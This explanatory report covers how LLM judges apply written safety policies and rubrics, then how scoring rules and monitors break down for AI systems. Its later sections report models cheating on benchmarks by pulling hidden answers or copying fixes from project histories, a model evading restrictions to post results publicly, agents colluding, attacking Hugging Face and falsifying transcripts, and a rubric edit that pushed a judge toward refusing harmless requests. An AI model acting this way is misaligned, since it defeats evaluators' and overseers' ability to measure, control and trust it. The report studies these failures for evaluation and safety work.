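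A model that can read a policy may still apply it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models had to classify each item under several policies at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of the items, and GPT-5 for 43.2%. This standard is strict, because with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get every label right for only about 47% of the items.

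OpenAI has not shown how well these models apply a policy in other languages. It did test their general knowledge in 14 languages, and the larger model at its highest reasoning setting scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this test does not directly measure classification under a policy, but a model that understands Yoruba much less well than Spanish probably also applies policies less well in it.

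According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, possibly because the examples contain distinctions missing from the written policy, although the classifiers may just benefit from more training on the task. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, also reads the policy, but OpenAI first trained it by rewarding it for matching experts' correct judgements, so it may have picked up some of their unwritten standards.

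By 2026, researchers were testing how far this flexibility extends. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents an image classifier meant to accept any policy written in ordinary language. *PolicyMem* (2026) trained a system on four of five lists of harms and tested it on the remaining one, repeated this for each list, and reports consistently strong results. These results are encouraging, but lists of harms tend to overlap, and a new list is easier to apply if it mostly names familiar dangers. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to a small classifier's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark whose own training policies it had been trained on, but brought only minor gains on two others. LLM judges can also fail to follow a policy that differs from those familiar to them.

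The right policy still has to be chosen for each case. In *RePolicy* (2026), a safety model for AI agents learns to pick the applicable policy from a library that also contains unrelated and made-up ones. Such a model could choose a policy for Japan only if somebody had written one and the record showed that the user was there.

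## How LLM judges fill the gaps in written rules

People who write rules for trained colleagues leave much to their judgement. A content moderator whose guidelines require answers to be "helpful, safe and brief" knows from training and past arguments with colleagues what to do when the safest answer is not the briefest. An LLM judge given the same guidelines also reaches a verdict, but it lacks that background and has to rely on what it learned elsewhere.

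A rule has a gap if its wording does not settle a case, so even a perfect reader would have to add something. If the wording does settle the case but the judge still tends to reach a different verdict, the judge has a habit. Better wording can close a gap but may not change a habit. Four studies from 2026 help distinguish gaps from habits.

### When two criteria conflict

Two answers to the question "Which number is larger: 66 or 11?" correctly give 66. The rubric also calls for two supporting facts and a maximum of nine words. One answer includes both facts but exceeds the limit because of filler, while the other stays within the limit but omits a fact. The rubric doesn't specify whether completeness or concision matters more.

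This pair comes from TradeoffBench, which Pan, Xia and colleagues built to test what judges do in such cases (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026). It uses strict Pareto comparison, in which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Here each answer is better on one criterion, so neither wins. If the shorter answer had included both facts, it would have won.

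To get a winner from the original pair, somebody has to add a weight. Let w be the weight on completeness and 1 − w the weight on concision. The longer answer scores w and the shorter one 1 − w, so the longer answer's lead is

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.

With w = 0.7 the longer answer wins by 0.4, and with w = 0.3 it loses by 0.4. The rubric allows both weights. Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when a judge names a winner without stating the extra premise that the verdict needs. The term describes the verdict, not what happens inside the model.

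An LLM judge cannot work out the weight w by reasoning better, because no value of w follows from the rubric. At most, it can detect that the weight is missing.

### What judges did on TradeoffBench

The tasks are simple enough for a program to check every answer against five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 have a winner under strict Pareto comparison, 289 are equal on every criterion, and 1,345 contain a conflict.

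In the main test, the judges saw five labels instead of the answers themselves. Each label showed which answer was better on one criterion. The judges were also given the Pareto rule and explicitly told not to use weights, priorities or majority voting. If the labels conflicted, they had to reply "underdetermined". Because the rule left no gap, any winner named in a conflict came from the judge rather than the rule.

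Six open models, run without a reasoning mode, correctly judged every pair in which the criteria did not conflict. When the criteria did conflict, the share of cases in which they named a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. In 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the first answer both before and after the researchers swapped the order. Across the six models, only 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all 577 went to the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the majority vote that the judges' instructions prohibited.

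Reasoning nearly eliminated this habit. Three open models that reasoned before replying named a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts. But GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, still named winners after the researchers removed the rule.

| What the judge received | Judges | Conflicts in which the judge named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and the strict rule | Six open models, no reasoning | 9–81% |
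| Labels and the strict rule | Three open models, with reasoning | 0.02% |
| The answers and the strict rule | GPT-6.1-sol | 0% |
| The answers and a rubric with no stated trade-off | GPT-6.1-sol | 44% |

The last row covers 200 conflicts, each tested in both orders. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all trials) it did not state the premise behind its choice. Its own scores for the criteria showed a conflict every time, so it had not overlooked the conflict. The researchers changed the output format as well as the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

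A human colleague who had to say which answer was better would probably pick one too, and nobody had told GPT-6.1-sol not to. But a developer who reads the verdict cannot see that a preference for completeness, for example, came from the judge rather than the written rules. The conflicts are also artificial, so these percentages do not measure how often judges do this in ordinary use.

### Policies that depart from the usual ones

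Companies often have good reasons for an unusual safety policy. A newspaper's writing tool has to describe violence, and a service in a country that restricts alcohol may want to block requests about wine. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 LLM judges would follow such policies. Their main dataset has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators labelled each one by topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any policy that used those labels.

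The ordinary policy covered five topics, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and generally allowed neutral information about them. One altered policy classed all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. To follow these policies, the judges needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%.

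The judges did not seem to need the ordinary policy either. When the researchers deleted it from the prompt, average accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points. A developer who tested a judge only on that policy would see that it agreed well with people and might conclude that it was following the written text.

Most of the judges could in principle follow an unfamiliar policy. They scored above 95% under a policy that classed any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Two of the three judges trained specifically for safety, Llama Guard and Nemotron Safety Guard, did markedly worse. The third, gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to read policies, did not have this trouble.

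The researchers then applied the ball-sports policy to the original requests. None of these mentioned sport, so even the dangerous ones counted as safe. Most judges followed the policy, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of the requests wrong. A developer might want this resistance to altered policies in a judge that strangers could try to manipulate. Across the altered safety policies, GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those that adapted least.

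### Why training may be the cause

Alloula and colleagues divide a verdict into two steps. The model first works out what a request is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy. They think safety training largely determines the outcome of the second step. If a model has learned to treat certain content as unsafe, a sentence in a prompt is not enough to change its verdict. A prompt can more easily change its verdict on a topic such as tennis, because the model has learned nothing about whether tennis is safe.

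To test this, they removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same policies. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies. Results on 194 English requests also support this explanation. These requests contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which would not have been in most of the models' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar term improved the judges' scores by about a tenth on average, so they used written information when they had no fixed view.

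The explanation fits these results, but nobody examined the training itself. The category prompt also differed in layout, stating for most topics what belonged in each category, and this may have helped. More changes did not always mean better verdicts. On requests alone, the neutral labels raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) from 57.5% to 68.1% under the policy that allowed self-harm content. But when the judges assessed chatbots' replies under the policy that banned every mention, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

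The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may adapt better. But until a developer has checked, a judge that seems to apply the company's policy may instead be applying the policy of the lab that trained it.

### The same policy in different words

A person who knows what a policy is for will apply it the same way after an editor rewords it without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) calls this property policy invariance, meaning that the verdict should depend on what the AI agent did and what the policy means, not on how the policy is worded.

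In one study, LLM judges read records of agents' actions and decided whether each was safe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy in three ways that should not have changed the verdicts. They rearranged sentences (for instance, from active to passive), replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version preserved the policy's strictness, scope, exceptions and three other features.

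Some verdicts change even if the policy does not, because a language model can respond differently to an identical prompt. Weng and colleagues measured this by running each prompt three times, at the setting meant to make the output least random, and counting how many pairs of runs disagreed. They subtracted this baseline from the share of verdicts that changed after rewording:

excess changes = changes after rewording − changes between identical runs.

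For DeepSeek-V3.2, about 14.1% of verdicts changed when the exceptions moved. The baseline was 5.0%, which leaves an excess of 9.1%.

| Judge | Changes between identical runs | Excess, all three rewordings | Excess, exceptions moved | Changes from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
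| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were ordinary variation, but without the baseline it would have looked like one of the most sensitive judges. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the study, showed no excess over the baseline. The paper gives 9.1% as the maximum, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after the researchers rearranged sentences. That model's figures are less certain because it often produced output the researchers could not read.

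For the test in the last column, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, so the verdicts should have changed. Nearly every change was from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should have been. Every judge changed at least four times as many verdicts for this real change as for cosmetic ones, so Weng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that judges respond to both with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart.

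These judges also seem far more responsive than the 13 that barely reacted to new safety policies. One likely reason is that the lenient policy kept the familiar risks and only raised the threshold, so judges did not have to call familiar dangers safe. Another is that the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, where a small change in threshold can reverse the verdict.

### Changes on clear cases

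Rewording can change an LLM judge's verdict even when the case is clear. One of the datasets has both a strict and a lenient human verdict for each case, and the researchers treated a case as clear if the two agreed. Between 18% and 43% of all the changes they observed in the judges' verdicts were on clear cases after a rewording that should have made no difference.

That is a share of the changes, not of all verdicts, and it includes ordinary variation. GPT-5.6-sol had a share of 31% even though rewording caused no changes beyond that variation. The excess over ordinary variation on clear cases alone is a more useful figure. It was 2.7% to 3.7% for three of the small judges, or roughly one clear verdict in thirty, and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

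Some rewordings may not have been as equivalent as the annotators thought. In one illustration, "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent", but a manager can authorise the release of a customer's file without the customer's consent. Weng and colleagues accept that moving an exception may change which duty stands out, so they treat 18–43% as an upper bound.

A stable verdict can also be wrong. In one example of a clear case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge called its behaviour unsafe in every run. The judge switched to "safe" after the exceptions in the written rules were moved, so the rewording appears to have corrected a mistake.

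Alloula and colleagues also reworded their prompts and found that most judges' accuracy hardly changed. The two results are compatible, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Alloula and colleagues also kept the definitions of the safety categories, whereas Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy itself.

### Edits that pass the usual checks

Teams often revise their rubrics, usually to make them clearer. They then check the new version on a benchmark with human verdicts and adopt it if the judge agrees with people at least as often as before. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) show that a revision can pass this check and still make the judge worse on the target domain, meaning the cases the team needs the judge for. They call this rubric-induced preference drift.

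The most extreme result came from the open model Qwen3-14B, which had to choose the less harmful of two replies. After the edits, its agreement with people on the benchmark rose slightly, from 68.6% to 70.6%. On the target domain, its agreement fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is little better than chance. For helpfulness, the largest loss was 9.5 points.

Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for edits that would do this, so the 27.9-point figure shows how much the check can miss rather than the typical effect of a revision. When they revised rubrics only to improve agreement on the benchmark, the same judge's accuracy on the four target domains changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. Careless revision can therefore cause unintended drift, but far less of it.

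Reading the new rubric is unlikely to reveal the problem. In blind comparisons, both people and language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a shorter account of the work, describes the edits as natural refinements that preserve the criteria, but the edits change the balance between them. One edited rubric treated not engaging as the safest course, so the judge began to prefer refusals even for harmless requests.

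This is mainly a gap in the rule. The original rubric named the criteria without fixing their relative importance, so an edit could change it. The same harmlessness rubric also cut the accuracy of two other judges by about 19 and 22 points, so the cause cannot be only a quirk of Qwen3-14B. In the notation used earlier, the benchmark tests R in c₀, and the team then uses R in c₁.

The drift can also spread to other models, because developers train them on judges' choices. On the target domains, an independent LLM judge preferred models trained on choices made with the edited rubrics to those trained on choices made with the originals only about 40% of the time.

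### Stating the trade-off

A trade-off missing from the rules can be written in as numbers. HealthBench uses points, and Rule Based Rewards uses weights. Someone then has to choose and defend the numbers, and these added decisions tend to be less reliable than the others.

Pan and colleagues measured this on HUMAINE, a collection of 30,425 comparisons in which people rated two AI systems on four criteria and chose an overall winner. Strict Pareto comparison decided 78% of the comparisons and contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of those the researchers could check. The researchers then required each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight, which also settles cases where three criteria favour one system and the fourth favours the other. This decided another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total, with an error rate of 3.9%.

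That error rate may be acceptable, but it was higher in MultiPref, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers inferred each rater's weights from at most four of their earlier choices. The inferred weights gave the wrong answer in 16 of the 106 added decisions the researchers could check (15.1%), compared with an error rate of 0.7% for strict Pareto comparison.

An LLM judge can score each criterion, and an ordinary program can then apply the stated trade-off. Pan and colleagues recommend this approach, which prevents majority voting but cannot correct the judge's scores. On 23 pairs where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable runs, even though it had been given the strict rule. It applied the rule perfectly to its own scores, but those scores differed from the raters'.

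People's scores differ too. When the researchers predicted a rater's overall choice from the average scores of three other raters instead of the rater's own scores, the error rate rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. So a team that states its trade-off still has to decide whose scores to apply it to.

### Letting the judge defer

A judge that may reply "underdetermined" does not have to invent a trade-off, but someone else then has to settle the case. On HUMAINE, strict Pareto comparison would leave 6,693 comparisons for people to review or for the developer to discard. Longer rubrics would probably leave more, since each extra criterion is another chance for a conflict. A typical HealthBench conversation has about 11 criteria, so two good answers would often each be better on at least one of them.

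Allowing a judge to defer also does little to correct its habits. A judge that has learned to treat all self-harm content as unsafe is unlikely to defer when the company's policy allows such content, because it doesn't treat the case as uncertain.

### Testing the judge on the policy in use

To catch a judge's habits, a team has to compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones under the team's own policy. Most of the cost is in labelling the cases. Labelling them by topic and severity, as Alloula and colleagues did, saves money later because a program can work out the correct verdicts for any new policy that uses the same distinctions. The comparison can also help a team choose a judge that follows instructions more readily, although Alloula and colleagues warn that such a judge is easier to mislead with false or irrelevant information.

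Weng and colleagues tested for sensitivity to wording with eight calls to the judge per case, three of them identical runs and five with altered policies. The calls cost little, but people need more time to certify that two versions of a policy mean the same as the policy gets longer. A team also cannot assume that another team's results will hold for its own policy, because a judge's sensitivity can depend on the policy. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one.

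Preference drift is the hardest problem to test for, because the test needs human verdicts from the target domain, and the team is using a benchmark because it lacks those verdicts. Ding and colleagues tried three easier safeguards. In the worst case, giving the judge examples with correct verdicts reduced the loss from 27.9 points to 25.3, and taking a majority vote of three judges reduced it to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark did not reduce the loss in that case, but it cut the loss from 9.5 points to 4.3 in one of the helpfulness tests. A second benchmark helps only if it resembles the target domain in the respect that the edit disturbed, and the team cannot know whether it does without some labelled cases from that domain.

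## Scoring rules and monitors that presuppose human conduct

A judge can apply a rule exactly as its author meant and still reach the wrong verdict, because the rule may make false assumptions about how the one being judged behaves. An examiner who marks an answer correct normally assumes that the candidate worked it out alone and in the way the question asked. Examiners know how human candidates usually cheat and watch for it, but AI systems cheat in ways that test designers had not prepared for. In June 2026, one model's score depended almost entirely on how its evaluators counted such behaviour.

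### How a time horizon is computed

METR, the organisation that had maintainers review AI patches, also estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

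METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and scores most attempts automatically. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and k controls how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which this chance is one half.

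Suppose a model passes 18 of 20 attempts at one-hour tasks and 14 of 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, but cheats in six of those 14. If the six count as failures, the model's horizon, the task length at which the fitted success curve crosses 50%, is about 10 hours. If they count as successes, it is about 91 hours, more than five times the length of the longest task. Only six of the 40 attempts are scored differently, but all six are on the long tasks, which largely determine the horizon.

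### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Cheating attempts count as | Horizon in the invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95% confidence interval |
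|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 24 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 91 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

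METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This shows how often the model did the task as set, but it underestimates the model's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It could also inflate the estimate if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts would then be the ones that were going well. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was able to give an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

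METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

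### Looking up the fix

Coding benchmarks built from real projects have a similar problem. The original contributor had no finished fix to copy. AI systems take the test years later, when the fix is public, so they can look it up during the test even if they never saw it in training.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from projects' histories. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe the same problem at their company, Poolside, where a coding model in training improved by 20% over a weekend. Its score of about 64% on SWE-Bench Pro would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The staff became suspicious because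 its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. They found that each task's copy of the project still contained its later history, including the fix, and that the model had been searching it.

The most detailed figures come from Cursor, which sells a coding assistant and its own model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then hid the projects' histories, restricted internet access and ran the tests again.

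| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

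Cursor competes with some of these companies, but its own model's score fell the most. The score of the older Claude model, Opus 4.6, barely changed, although it had the same access to the fixes. The open test worked for Opus 4.6 because that model seldom gained from looking up the fixes, and it stopped working for a successor that did. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with open access but only 6 with restricted access, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappears.

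### Could the model have solved the task anyway?

Jain's figures also show why reclassifying runs is a poor way to correct a score. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieval, those successes make up about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Counting them all as failures would leave about 32%. But when the model could no longer look things up, it scored 73%, so it could apparently have passed most of those tasks without help. (It may have remembered some of the fixes.)

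Dan and colleagues found much the same while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model had copied the fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those with GitHub blocked. Rerunning tasks with the shortcut blocked is therefore much more informative than deciding how to count the original runs, though it costs more and works only if the evaluators find every shortcut.

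The effect of a leak depends on the model and the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing the later history, and no model's score rose. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) put the effect of the history in SWE-Bench Pro at up to 6.9% for the models it affected. Cursor measured larger falls on SWE-Bench Pro for Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5, probably partly because it also restricted web access, and Opus 4.8 had found most of its fixes on the web.

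METR thinks that prompts and task wording can also influence cheating rates, and Jain reports more attempts to cheat when the instructions told a model to keep working without stopping. A cheating rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

### Rules against looking

Most of the repairs remove the opportunity to game the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding each project's history until grading and blocking GitHub, but warns that more powerful models may find other ways to cheat. Dan and colleagues' version allows network connections only to the model.

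*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) applies a blunt rule to agents whose settings do not allow the commands for reading a project's history to be fully disabled. It marks any successful run as a failure if the run's record contains either of two such commands. The rule rests on the tacit assumption that anyone who reads the history is looking for the answer. Programmers also read it to learn why a colleague wrote a line in a certain way, so the rule will fail some honest work. However, it is easy to check, and a team might accept a few lost passes if it cares more about keeping copied fixes out of its scores.

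Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as cheating. In a graphics task from another benchmark, an agent searched for similar problems and found a program that, according to Adams and colleagues, had inspired the task but was not a direct copy of it. Relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill, and they were unwilling to dismiss it as cheating. In ordinary work, a developer who found an existing fix for a bug would be foolish not to use it.

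Poolside told the model not to use online solutions specific to the task or copy from elsewhere in the project. This reduced the cheating but did not end it. The instruction still helps the evaluator because it states a condition that had been tacit, so a violation can be treated as disobedience rather than a possible misunderstanding of what the test was for.

### Watching one action at a time

Monitors can also rely on assumptions about conduct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that many safety controls for AI assistants deal with individual actions. They block a forbidden action and ask the user to approve a sensitive one. In symbols, such a monitor flags a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ only if

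R(a₁) or R(a₂) or … or R(aₙ)

is true. It misses a sequence that nobody would approve as a whole if each step looks acceptable.

OpenAI found such sequences while its staff were using a new model that could work for very long periods. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, the user told it to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, while the benchmark's own instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restriction on outside access and posted them publicly. In another case, a check stopped it from recovering other systems' private solutions, so it changed its approach to avoid the check and openly said so in its comments to the user.

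Two assumptions failed here: that misconduct would show in a single action, and that a model would give up when blocked. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue.

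Long runs also make false alarms more likely. Suppose a check wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A person who takes 50 actions has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, but an agent that takes 2,000 has an 86% chance. Reading the whole sequence may also help here, if the context shows that an odd-looking step is harmless. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

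To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. It gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way during the replays. One miss was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The low-severity rating may partly reflect luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

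OpenAI's post is good evidence that checks on single actions missed something, but it does not trace those checks to any expert's rule of thumb. Engineers may check single actions simply because doing so is quick and can stop an action before it happens. Investigators of human misconduct often look at patterns over time, as the file-counting rule did, so an expert's heuristic might have worked better than OpenAI's control.

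### Agents that were meant to work alone

A test score normally describes one test-taker. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

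Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that an unintended flaw in the benchmark had made impossible. Agents with the same task formed teams, so a pass could no longer be credited to one agent alone. Failures were also hard to interpret, because some agents volunteered for experiments that risked their own task to gain information for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

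Collaboration also undermines the statistics. If n runs fall into groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With invented values of m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, 1,200 runs would be worth about 203. An evaluator who treated them as independent would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

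The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way, and they put a lot of effort into getting round this check. OpenAI's set-up had no such check, so a correct answer would have passed however the agent got it.

METR attributes the contact between agents to shared infrastructure that did not keep its users' activity separate. This was an engineering weakness, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it came from an expert's way of judging people. The evaluators may have readily assumed isolation because earlier test-takers had not tried to find each other, but this is only an inference. METR did not investigate OpenAI's repairs or how well its safeguards work.

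### Tests validated on people

Even an AI system that works honestly and alone may get a score that does not mean what it would mean for a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a psychological or educational test is a measuring instrument calibrated on a particular population. Its designers choose questions, give them to a sample of people, and keep those whose answers vary with the trait they want to measure. For a question i, a simple model of the answer is

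Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is a constant, εᵢ is noise, and λᵢ, the loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Scores are comparable between two groups only if people with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to, a property called measurement invariance.

Sühr and colleagues tested this by giving a personality questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 one hundred times. One item, on whether the respondent is "inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to indicate open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%.

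Average scores can hide such a difference. Many questionnaires reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "is often quiet" lowers the score for sociability. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, its average is 3, which is close to a typical human average, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

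The GPT-4 experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The human loading reflects differences between 470 people, but the 100 GPT-4 runs all came from one model. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, the small variations in their answers might not follow the pattern found across people either, but that would not show that the person had no personality. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. Comparing scores with behaviour would give better evidence, and they cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which tests for sexism, racism and morality failed this kind of check in language models.

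The argument also applies to professional exams. People who have learned enough law to pass a bar exam rarely invent court cases, so the exam has little need to test for it. A language model might pass and still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Their example illustrates the danger of trusting a system too much, but it doesn't show that the lawyers relied on an exam score.

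Human tests are still useful for AI. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models, at least those trained on the same data. A developer who needs to know whether a model can answer tax questions can reasonably test it on tax questions. But it would be a mistake to infer from a good score that the model has the other abilities and habits of a person with the same score.

### What reviewers can still recognise

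Some signals that people learned from judging other people also work on models. The Poolside staff distrusted a sudden improvement that appeared on only one test, much as a teacher might distrust a weak pupil's perfect essay. Reviewers who read the transcripts could then see the model finding the fix and copying it. This is compatible with Sühr and colleagues' argument because the reviewers were looking for an act, which is the same whether a person or a model does it, and were not trying to measure a hidden trait.

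Adams and colleagues point out that an LLM judge built to detect known forms of cheating will catch only those forms, so they also have people read samples of transcripts. Reviewers need the transcripts to be accurate. In the ExploitGym runs, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

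The models also often state in their reasoning that they are cheating, which has helped reviewers. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. It credits OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

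## Formulas and checklists that match or beat the experts behind them

Leaving conditions out of a rule is often harmless. MYCIN roughly matched the specialists although its rules omitted the reasons for those rules, and a chatbot that OpenAI trained with short written rules refused fewer safe requests than one trained on people's ratings. Psychologists have tested this more directly by building a formula from one expert's judgements and comparing its predictions with the expert's. The formula's predictions are usually more accurate, though often by very little.

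### Clinicians against formulas of themselves

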